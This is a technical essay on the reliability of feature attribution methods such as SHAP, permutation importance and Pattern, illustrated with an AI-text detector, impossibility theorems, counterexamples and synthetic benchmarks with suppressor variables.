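Correlation isn't the only reason why SHAP and permutation importance disagree. Ewald and colleagues note that SHAP summaries depend only on the model's predictions and not on the true labels. A feature that moves the score without making it any more accurate will therefore look important. To see this, suppose that a detector's score is $g(X) + cN$, where $N$ is pure noise, unrelated to the other features $X$ and to the label $Y$, and $c$ is not zero. If $\mu$ is the average of $N$, its SHAP value in any one case is $c(N - \mu)$. The mean absolute SHAP is

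$$|c| \, E|N - \mu| > 0$$

and the label doesn't appear in it. For the permutation importance, write $R = Y - g(X)$ for the part of the label that the rest of the model misses, and $\tilde N$ for the shuffled noise. Under squared error,

$$\text{PI}_N = E\big[(R - c\tilde N)^2\big] - E\big[(R - cN)^2\big] = 2c\,\text{Cov}(R, N)$$

The terms in $N^2$ and $\tilde N^2$ cancel because shuffling doesn't change a feature's distribution. The remaining term is the covariance between the noise and the missed part of the label, which measures how much the two vary together. The noise is unrelated to both $X$ and $Y$, so the covariance is zero, and therefore the permutation importance is zero too.

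For instance, let $N$ be noise that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and add $0.1N$ to the score in the example. $N$'s mean absolute SHAP value is 0.10, half of A's. The noise raises the detector's squared error by $0.1^2 = 0.01$ both before and after shuffling, so its permutation importance is zero. Retraining without $N$ would remove the extra error, so its refit importance is −0.01.

The result for permutation importance holds on average over new cases. A regression gives weight to a noise feature because the feature correlated by chance with the labels in the training data. If least squares produced the weight of 0.1, the covariance between $R$ and $N$ in the training data would also be 0.1, and the permutation importance on that data would be $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.02$.

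## Theoretical results on what an attribution implies

SHAP values depend only on a detector's outputs and the background sample. The detector enters Shapley's formula only through $v(S)$, an average of its outputs, so two detectors that give every input the same score have the same SHAP values, even if they work differently inside. Researchers call this implementation invariance. *Understanding hate speech*, a paper on explaining hate-speech classifiers, lists it as an axiom of Integrated Gradients. This is another attribution method, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the case being explained.

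### Attributions and internal mechanism

Suppose that, in the detector with the score $0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB$, A and B are phrases common among people writing in a second language. If both phrases are present, one version of the software classifies the writer as a non-native speaker and then adds 0.4 to the score. A second version doesn't classify the writer and looks up the score in a table with four entries. Both versions give every text the same score, so their SHAP values are also the same.

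A regulator cannot tell from these values whether the software classifies writers by first language. Unlimited queries wouldn't help either, because the two versions give the same output for every input. Someone has to inspect the code or the network itself. But the distinction may not matter to a student who complains about an unfair flag, since the student would get the same result from either version.

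*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares methods like SHAP with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network from its internal activations. SHAP applies one fixed formula to every model, while mechanistic researchers generally look for a measurement informative about the particular model they are studying.

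The version of TreeSHAP that needs no background sample is an exception to implementation invariance, because the training counts it uses depend on the order of the tests in the tree. Suppose A and B each equal 1 in half of the training cases and agree in 80% of them. Two trees produce identical outputs, but one tests A first and the other tests B first. When only B = 1 is known, the first tree gives its two A branches equal weight, so the expected score is 0.50. The second tree follows its B = 1 branch, where 80% of the training cases have A = 1, so the expected score is 0.68.

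For a text with both features, the first tree gives A 0.295 and B 0.095, while the second gives A 0.13 and B 0.26. The ranking flips because of how the training software happened to arrange the tests. These values depend on the model's internals, but they are no better a guide to what the detector does.

### Whether the score would rise

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that using a positive SHAP value to infer that raising the feature would raise the score can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties of Shapley values, linearity and efficiency (also called completeness). Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP values have both properties, but the proof does not cover conditional SHAP values.

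A detector with a single feature shows the problem. By completeness, the feature's SHAP value equals the text's score minus the average score. The table gives the scores of three invented detectors that use only word variety. The essay has a word variety of 0.60, and the four texts in the background sample have values of 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75.

| Word variety | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
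|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 (the essay) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Background average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP value for the essay | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The SHAP value is +0.20 with all three detectors, but if the student uses slightly more varied words, the score rises with Detector 1, stays the same with Detector 2 and falls with Detector 3.

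Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a hypothesis test. An auditor sees the attributions for one case and must decide whether the score would rise if the feature increased by a given amount. The auditor may use any rule, including one that involves chance. The rule's sensitivity is the probability of correctly reporting a rise, taken for whichever model makes that probability lowest. Its specificity is the same worst-case probability for correctly reporting no rise. The theorem states that

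$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

An auditor can achieve a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1 without looking at the attributions. For example, reporting a rise at random 70% of the time gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The proof generalises the table. For every model whose score rises, there is another with the same attributions whose score does not. The auditor sees the same numbers for both and so reports a rise with the same probability, $p$. This report is correct with probability $p$ for the first model and $1-p$ for the second, so the worst-case probabilities of being correct for the two kinds of model cannot add up to more than 1. The same argument applies to whether the score reacts to the feature at all, as comparing Detectors 1 and 2 shows. A student deciding what to change in an essay needs to know whether the score will rise, and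 an auditor checking for a shortcut needs to know whether the score reacts to the feature.

The argument requires a class of models flexible enough to change how the score varies near the case and compensate elsewhere. The background must also contain cases far enough away for that compensation to affect the average. Neural networks easily meet the first condition, but linear models do not, because changing the slope near one case changes it everywhere.

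The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions could in principle be much more reliable on trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on trained neural networks. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the share of real effects that a test detects against its false-alarm rate as the cut-off for reporting an effect varies. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the attributions often did little better. This is more worrying than the theorem alone because nobody had designed these networks to be misleading.

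Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To tell the three detectors apart, an auditor could submit the essay twice, with a word variety of 0.60 and then 0.65. Answering such questions for many features over a range of changes takes more queries, but SHAP values also require many. Exact values for ten features and 100 background cases would take 102,400 queries. Direct queries are more informative than SHAP values if the auditor can change one feature at a time, which is difficult when the input is a text.

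### A decisive feature with a SHAP value of zero

Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and their co-workers have criticised another inference, which uses the size of a SHAP value to judge whether the feature mattered for the prediction. One of their early papers, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), argued that even exact SHAP values can assign incorrect importance. If this is right, the problem would remain with unlimited queries and no estimation error.

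A feature's relevance to a prediction can be defined logically. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their values in the given case guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

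*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the conflict with two features that each equal 0 or 1, where all four possible inputs are equally likely. The output is 1 when feature 1 equals 1. When feature 1 equals 0, the output is 3/2 if feature 2 equals 1 and −1/2 if feature 2 equals 0. The input to explain is (1, 1).

Feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1. Feature 2 does not, because the output would be 3/2 if feature 1 changed. Feature 1 is therefore relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. The SHAP calculation starts from the expected outputs:

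$$v(\varnothing) = \tfrac{3}{4}, \qquad v(\{1\}) = 1, \qquad v(\{2\}) = \tfrac{5}{4}, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = 1$$

There are two orders in which to add the features, so the SHAP values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \tfrac{5}{4}\big) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tfrac{5}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The feature that determines the output has an attribution of zero, and the other feature has the whole attribution. This is true of both marginal and conditional values, which are equal here because the features are independent.

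Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, trace the problem to the use of averages. Outputs for inputs unlike the case being explained affect $v(S)$, so someone who chooses those outputs can change the SHAP values at will. In a general version of the example, the outputs without feature 1 are $1 + 2\alpha$ and $1 - 6\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is any nonzero number. Feature 1 still gets a SHAP value of zero, and feature 2 gets $\alpha$. The version above has $\alpha = 1/4$.

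The early examples could be criticised as artificial. One has four classes labelled 0, 1, 4 and 7, and averaging class labels makes little sense. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), by the same researchers, responds by constructing smooth models with the same defect, including ones that are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the output can change only so fast as the input changes. It also proves that yes-or-no classifiers with these conflicts exist for every number of features from three up. With four or more features, an irrelevant feature can have the largest SHAP value.

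The conflict is milder for a small yes-or-no detector that flags any text with A, and also any text with B but not C. For a text with all three, A guarantees the flag. The detector would not flag a text with B and C but not A, so B and C do not guarantee the flag even together and are therefore irrelevant. If all eight combinations are equally likely, the SHAP values are 0.417 for A, 0.042 for B and −0.083 for C. The two irrelevant features have non-zero values, but A's value is much larger, so few readers would be badly misled.

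How often a trained detector resembles the two-feature example instead is an empirical question. The proofs show that bad cases exist for many kinds of model, and a designer can produce as many as desired. A high SHAP value therefore does not logically imply that a feature is relevant, but the proofs do not show whether the inference usually works.

### Corrected scores and their cost

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva do not blame Shapley's formula. They argue in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) that the fault lies with the value function, and they propose replacing it. In the version that they now use, the value of a set of features is

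$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature's corrected score is then the share of orders in which adding it makes the known features sufficient. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure voters' power by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the two-feature example, feature 1 completes a sufficient set in both orders, so it gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

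The table compares the two kinds of score over all four inputs.

| Input | Output | SHAP, feature 1 | SHAP, feature 2 | Corrected, feature 1 | Corrected, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average size | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Mean absolute SHAP ranks feature 2 first, but the corrected scores rank feature 1 first. A third measure, the average change in output when a feature is switched, is 1 for both. Switching feature 1 changes the output by 0.5 or 1.5, depending on feature 2, and switching feature 2 changes it by 2 or not at all.

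Unlike SHAP values, the corrected scores do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, because they are never negative. They also do not reflect how far the output moves, because they are designed to stay the same when the outputs are relabelled, as long as different outputs stay different. A feature that can move a detector's score from 0.70 to 0.71 may therefore count as much as one that can move it from 0.70 to 0.10.

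Attributions based on which sets of features guarantee the output can be useless when the output is a continuous score. In a logistic regression with 14 features and no zero weights, changing any one feature changes the score. Only the full set of 14 therefore guarantees the exact score, and every feature gets 1/14, whether its weight is large or tiny. To avoid this, the analyst has to explain the flag instead of the score, or choose a tolerance $\delta$ within which two scores count as the same.

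That choice can change which features are relevant. Multiplying the outputs of the two-feature example by 0.4 and adding 0.3 turns them into plausible detector scores. The score is 0.7 whenever feature 1 is present. Without feature 1, it is 0.9 if feature 2 is present and 0.1 if not. The SHAP values for (1, 1) become 0 and 0.10. If the detector flags texts that score above 0.5, then 0.7 and 0.9 both produce a flag, and either feature alone guarantees one. Both features are now relevant, with corrected scores of 0.5 each. The contrast between relevant and irrelevant features in the original example depends on treating 0.7 and 0.9 as different predictions.

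The corrected scores also take a lot of computation, since nobody has found a fast exact algorithm. The researchers' program, nuSHAP, samples random orders of the features, much like permutation sampling for ordinary SHAP values, and checks whether each resulting set is sufficient. This check is quick for some families of models, but for complex ones it means confirming that no combination of the remaining features changes the prediction. An outsider with query access can disprove sufficiency with one counterexample, but proving it requires querying every combination, which is impossible when features are continuous.

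For complex models, nuSHAP therefore checks only a sample of cases. It treats a set of features as sufficient if every sampled case that shares their values with the case being explained also has the same prediction. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". Their method also divides continuous features into bins or counts nearby values as equal. If the bins are very narrow, hardly any sampled case will match the one being explained, so even a single feature may count as sufficient because the sample contains no counterexample.

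Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average overlap was 0.84 on iris flower data with four features, at most 0.08 on insurance data with 85 features, and zero on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the smallest datasets but fair for the largest. Low overlap shows that the measures differ in practice, but not which is better, because the experiment has no independent standard of importance.

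The reported running times are also similar. Explaining a digit took 281 seconds with SHAP and 49 with nuSHAP, but SHAP was faster on several small datasets. However, nuSHAP reused samples that SHAP had already drawn, so its times may leave out much of the time spent running the model.

### Wrong values or a wrong reading?

A defender of SHAP can accept every number in the two-feature example. The output at (1, 1) is 1, the average is 3/4, and the SHAP values correctly divide the difference of 1/4 between the features. Knowing the value of feature 1 rules out both the highest and lowest outputs. Learning it first raises the expected output by 1/4, while learning it after feature 2 lowers the expected output by 1/4, so its SHAP value of zero is the average of two nonzero effects. On this view, the mistake is to use SHAP values, which explain the output's distance from the average, to judge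 which features guarantee the output.

The null player property supports this defence. It requires a value of zero for any feature that has no effect on any subset, but it doesn't imply that a feature with a value of zero has no effect. Feature 2 changes the output whenever feature 1 is 0, so it isn't a null player and can have a non-zero value without violating the property.

Huang and Marques-Silva consider this reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They doubt that anyone could give SHAP values a meaning that would not mislead human decision-makers. They also point out that Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to classifiers before SHAP existed, justified them by saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a value of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that the counterexamples disprove that interpretation.

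The disagreement is about what "influence" means. Feature 2 has no influence on the model's output while feature 1 stays at 1, but it does elsewhere. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement is true in that second sense, so the defence is mathematically sound. It is less clear whether people understand the numbers that way. Someone told that feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero will probably conclude that changing it would make no difference, when it is the only feature whose change alone would alter the output. Experts have not settled the matter. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) was rejected by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and recommends that readers look at the public reviews.

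Bordt and colleagues offer a more general way to think about the dispute. They describe an explanation as a statistic of a function. A mean reduces a dataset to one number, and SHAP reduces a function $f$, a distribution of cases $\mathcal{D}$ and a case $x$ to a short list of numbers:

$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k$$

Here $k$ is the length of the list, for example one number per feature. Calculating the list correctly does not show what it can be used for. A statistic has an interpretation, in their sense, only if it captures an intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. A classifier's error rate has one, since it indicates how often new cases will get the wrong label. So does a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to differ to change the prediction.

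Two kinds of argument can support the claim that a formula captures an intuitive idea. One shows that several independent attempts to formalise the idea are equivalent, as happened with computable functions in the 1930s. The other lists the properties that any acceptable formula must have and proves that only one formula has them all. Shapley's uniqueness theorem looks like an argument of the second kind, but it leaves open the choice of value function, and most of the disagreement about SHAP is over that choice.

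Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attribution fails the first test, because different methods give very different answers about which features are important. They conclude that the methods cannot all be formalising the same idea. This is convincing, but a single method can still formalise something. SHAP answers a precise question, though rarely the one a student or a regulator has in mind: how much does the expected score change when this feature becomes known, on average over all orders in which the features could be revealed?

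Bordt and colleagues' comparison of SHAP values with p-values suggests that a careful definition in a manual is unlikely to prevent misreadings of SHAP. A p-value is clearly defined as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, yet scientists still regularly mistake it for the probability that there is no effect. SHAP values are more complicated and have a less obvious use. Bordt and colleagues expect tools like SHAP to be useful mainly to people with training in data science.

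These results are also a reason to use a direct measure wherever one exists. To find out whether a detector flags non-native writers more often, an auditor should compare the flag rates for native and non-native writers. A SHAP value of zero for a writer's first language would be poor evidence of fairness. A model's supplier can also make attributions misleading on purpose.

### Where the inferences are valid

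In a linear model, a SHAP value can be used to work out how the output changes with the feature. The marginal SHAP value is the weight times the feature's difference from the background average, so dividing by that difference gives the weight, which is the same for every text. The sign alone is not enough to tell whether increasing the feature raises the output, because it also depends on whether the feature is above or below average. Suppose word variety has a weight of 4 and an average of 0.55. Its SHAP value is +0.20 for a text at 0.60 and −0.20 for a text at 0.50, although increasing word variety would raise the output for both. In a logistic regression, the output explained is the weighted total, and a higher total always means a higher score.

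Even in a linear model, a text with exactly average word variety gets a SHAP value of zero for that feature, however large its weight is, so a zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect on the model's output.

Additive models are more flexible. They give each feature its own curve, $g_i$, and add up the results, so the output is $c + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$ for some constant $c$. The SHAP value is the height of the curve at the text's value minus its average height:

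$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - E[g_i(X_i)]$$

One such value does not show whether the curve is rising or falling. The three detectors in the word-variety table are additive, since they have only one feature, and their SHAP values for the essay are identical. However, plotting the SHAP values of many texts against word variety shows where the score rises and falls. For Detector 1, the values at the five levels of word variety are −0.20, 0, +0.20, +0.30 and −0.10, which are its scores minus 0.50.

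Bordt and colleagues use additive models to show that explanations answer only specific questions. A reader can tell from the model's curves how the prediction would change if an input changed, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once in use, since that also depends on which cases it receives.

If SHAP values are exact and marginal, a non-zero value proves that the detector responds to the feature for at least one combination of inputs, even when features interact. This follows from the null player property. The combination may be one that no real text has. In the two-feature example, feature 2's value of 1/4 is valid evidence that the detector uses feature 2.

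Second, if the features are independent, a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every possible input has no effect at all. One can split any model's output into separate pieces $f_S$, one for each subset of features, so that the pieces are uncorrelated with one another and each averages to zero, apart from a constant. The piece for two features, for example, contains only what they contribute jointly. A SHAP value gives each feature an equal share of every piece in which it takes part:

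$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x)}{|S|}, \qquad E[\phi_i^2] = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\text{Var}(f_S)}{|S|^2}$$

The second sum is zero only if every piece involving the feature is zero. Feature 1 has a SHAP value of zero for two of the four inputs in the table, but its values of 0.50 and −0.50 for the other two show that it matters. An analyst who looks at many cases is therefore much less likely to overlook an important feature than one who looks at a single case.

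All of these inferences concern only the detector, not the world. A linear detector may give a large weight to a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the label but helps by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP among the methods that then assign importance to the suppressor. When features are correlated, retraining may also change the weights, and with them the SHAP values.

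## Tests on data whose informative features are known

An analysis might rank text length second among a detector's features. To check whether length helps to tell AI-written texts from human ones, an analyst would need a list of the features that carry information about the label, and real datasets don't come with one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses two common substitutes. Some researchers scramble or remove the top-ranked features and check that accuracy falls, but a feature can pass this test without having any relation to the label. Others ask experts whether the ranking looks sensible, but an expert may reject a correct ranking because it reflects a pattern that nobody has noticed.

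Researchers choose which features are informative in synthetic data, so they can train a classifier on it and check whether an explanation of the classifier identifies those features.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Let the label $z$ be +1 for AI-written texts and −1 for human-written ones, with both equally common. Let $n$ be noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 4, unrelated to the label. The detector has two features:

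$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The rule $f = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the label exactly. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best guess from $x_1$ alone is right only 69% of the time, and a guess from $x_2$ alone is no better than chance. So $x_2$ helps only by cancelling the noise in $x_1$, which makes it a suppressor variable.

Text length could play this role in a real detector. Word variety tends to fall as texts get longer, so a detector that adjusts word variety for length can better separate AI-written from human-written texts, even if both have the same range of lengths.

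To find the permutation importance, let $z'$ and $n'$ be the label and noise of another randomly chosen text. The rule makes no errors on the original data, so the importance is simply the squared error after shuffling:

$$\text{PI}_1 = E\big[(z - (z' + n' - n))^2\big] = 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10$$

$$\text{PI}_2 = E\big[(z - (z + n - n'))^2\big] = 4 + 4 = 8$$

The variances add up because the terms are independent and average zero. With a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, the importances of the two features are $2 + 2\sigma^2$ and $2\sigma^2$, so the noisier $x_1$ is, the more alike the features look. At a noise variance of 100, the importances are 202 and 200.

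The rule is linear, so the marginal SHAP value of $x_2$ is its weight of −1 times its difference from the average of 0:

$$\phi_2 = -1 \times (x_2 - 0) = -n$$

An AI-written text with $n = 2$ has $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$. Its SHAP values are +3 and −2, which add up to the output of 1.

Conditional values are smaller, but $x_2$ still gets some credit. Knowing only $x_2$ leaves the expected output at zero, because $x_2$ is unrelated to the label. Knowing only that $x_1 = 3$ raises it to 0.64 if the noise is normal, and also knowing $x_2$ raises it to 1. The conditional SHAP value of $x_2$ is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.64) = 0.18$, all from the ordering that adds $x_1$ first.

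### Which methods give the suppressor zero

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what a range of methods give for a whole family of such problems. The noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, and only $x_1$ contains the label. The best linear rule has weights in the ratio

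$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

The best rule ignores $x_2$ only if the two noises are uncorrelated. Otherwise $x_2$ has a non-zero weight, which may be larger than the weight of $x_1$. With $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$, the weight of $x_2$ is about twice that of $x_1$.

Most of the methods then assign importance to $x_2$. They include permutation importance, marginal and conditional SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one case. Counterfactual explanations have the same problem, since the smallest change that flips the decision alters both features.

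The methods that give $x_2$ exactly zero all use how features vary together in the data. One of them, Pattern, calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example, the output always equals $z$, which has no covariance with $x_2$. PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend this idea to neural networks. M-plots show the average output among cases with the same value of a feature, which gives a flat line for $x_2$. FIRM measures how much that average varies.

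The Shapley value of $x_2$ can also be zero, depending on the value function. Wilming and colleagues considered a value function based on $R^2$, the share of the label's variance that a linear model explains. If an analyst fits a separate model for each subset of features, $x_2$ gets credit, because adding it to $x_1$ raises $R^2$ from 0.2 to 1. If the analyst instead fits a single model and splits its $R^2$ into each feature's weight times that feature's correlation with the label, $x_2$ gets zero, because its correlation with the label is zero.

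The table applies the measures to the original example. The SHAP rows assume normal noise, and refit importance compares the best linear rules.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 10 | 8 |
| Refit importance | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 1.79 | 1.60 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Shapley values of $R^2$, separate models | 0.60 | 0.40 |
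| Shapley values of $R^2$, one model | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance with the output (Pattern) | 1 | 0 |

All the measures rank $x_1$ first, and the formulas imply that permutation importance and mean absolute marginal SHAP do so throughout this two-feature family. The importances here would mislead an analyst who treats every feature with a sizeable importance as a sign of AI writing, but not one who looks only at the top-ranked feature.

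### A benchmark with 64 pixels

With more features, even the ranking can be wrong. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023), used artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels, or 64 features, covered in correlated noise. The label changed the pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the label changed the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right to remove the distractor's effect from the upper left, even though the upper right contained no information about the label.

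The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained logistic regressions on them. At the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The main measure was the probability that an explanation gave a randomly chosen informative pixel more importance than a randomly chosen uninformative one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect explanation would score 1. A second measure used only the pixels with the highest importance. It hardly penalised an explanation for missing informative pixels, because a classifier may not need them all.

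Permutation importance and LIME levelled off at about 0.6 on the main measure, even when the classifier was almost perfect. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1 when the signal was strongest. Permutation importance gave the uninformative upper right corner more weight than the highly informative lower left. When the researchers removed the signal from the lower left, so that classifiers had to rely more on cancelling noise, the false attributions got worse.

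The winning methods had an advantage because the correct answers were the pixels associated with the label, and these methods measure association with the output of a classifier that predicts the label well. The result is good evidence that the other methods do not reliably identify associated features, but weaker evidence that Pattern explains classifiers better in general.

### Nonlinear classifiers and text

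In a linear problem, covariance is enough to find the informative features. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, studied a problem where it isn't. Two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, determine the label, which is positive when they have the same sign. The classifier sees

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

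where $d$ is noise. The best rule checks the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, so it needs $x_3$ to remove the noise from the other two. On 2,500 simulated cases, LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients all gave $x_3$ substantial importance.

Gjølbye and colleagues' own method, PatternLocal, reduced it to almost zero. PatternLocal starts with a linear approximation of the classifier around one case, as LIME does, and then measures how each feature varies with that approximation's output in nearby training cases. In larger tests on images of simple shapes, it did much better than the other explanation methods on nonlinear tasks. But when the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, it was no better than simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the classifier. PatternLocal also needs representative training data, which an outsider with query access may not have.

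*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations can distinguish an informative feature from an uninformative one in otherwise real images. Neural networks were trained to classify pictures of cats and dogs, some of which had an added translucent watermark. In one version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark, which made it a useful shortcut. In another, half of each class had it, and in a third, no training image did. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the shortcut. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale as above, their ability to rank dogs above cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes.

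The explanations barely reflected this difference. In all three versions, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. For Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from a network's gradients, the presence of the watermark explained 63% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark was informative or merely common in the training data explained 2%. The other four methods gave similar results.

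The reference point may partly explain this. If it is a black image, bright pixels tend to get larger SHAP values. Consistent with this, when Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had high numbers, Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more. Some of the attributions may also have been right about the networks. Those trained without watermarks scored 0.87 instead of 0.90 on the test with watermarks on half of each class, so their outputs did react to a mark they had never seen in training. Even so, someone using these explanations to look for shortcuts would have suspected all three sets of networks of using one.

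The test in *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses classifiers that are more like text detectors. The researchers took 1,610 sentences from plot summaries of well-known books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each, changing only gendered words such as "she" and "her". The classifiers had to identify the version, so the changed words were the ones an explanation should mark as important. The researchers adapted BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of text, to this task in several ways and measured the share of total importance that fell on the changed words.

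In the test that changed only the words for the grammatical subject, most methods put less than a quarter of the importance on the right words, although the adapted models were 90% to 99% accurate. Integrated Gradients did best with BERT, followed by LIME and Gradient SHAP. Of these, only LIME works with query access alone. No method matched a simple baseline that ignored the model and measured which words went with which label. This baseline suits the dataset because single words almost determine the label, but it would be less useful if the label depended on combinations of words.

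Errors in the explanations may not be the only reason for the low scores. Scores were higher for a small network trained only on these sentences. BERT had already learned associations between gender and other words, such as those for traditional roles, and may have used them. An explanation that correctly reported this would score lower.

### Limits of synthetic tests

How much a synthetic test shows about other data depends on what its designers include. The main synthetic test in *Hide&Seek* (2026), for example, uses eleven independent features. Some matter only for certain cases, which makes the test demanding. But independent features cannot cancel one another's noise, so the test has no suppressors, which are features that help prediction only by cancelling noise in other features. A method could therefore score perfectly and still assign importance to suppressors in other data. The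 paper's separate test on credit data does have highly correlated features.

The tests also don't show how common suppressors are in practice. Wilming and colleagues say this is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields, and they recommend simulations that resemble the intended application. Real suppressors are also unlikely to be completely unrelated to the label. If AI-written texts are slightly longer on average than human ones, length carries a little information about the label as well as cancelling noise, and it is unclear how much importance it should get.

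A useful compromise for a detector is to plant a known cue in real texts, as Clark and colleagues did with images. An analyst could add a harmless phrase to most of the AI-written training texts and few of the human ones, retrain the detector, and check whether the explanation identifies the phrase. Adding the same phrase to equal shares of both classes would serve as a control. The test requires access to the training data and procedure, and a method that identifies a planted phrase may still miss a subtler cue.

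### Is the suppressor important?

These benchmarks count importance given to a suppressor as an error. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Stefan Haufe and colleagues defend this standard, under which a feature should get non-zero importance only if it is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property, and argue that people already take importance scores to imply such an association. Suppose a blood marker for a disease has a different normal level in men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose more accurately by adjusting for sex. A doctor who sees that sex is important to the model may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease, or may distrust a model that is working well.

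The opposing view is that $x_2$ is important because the model uses it and would be much less accurate without it. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, interprets permutation importance and similar measures as how much a model's predictions rely on a feature, not as statistical dependence in general. Ewald and colleagues note that no single score can measure both a feature's association with the label on its own and its association given the other features. In the example, $x_2$ alone has no association with the label, but it determines the label completely once $x_1$ is known.

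Haufe and colleagues' standard also has a problem with features that are informative only in combination. In Gjølbye and colleagues' example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each unrelated to the label, like $x_3$. A strict test of single features would reject all three, leaving no features to explain a classifier that works. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that testing features one at a time is not enough and propose using causal knowledge instead.

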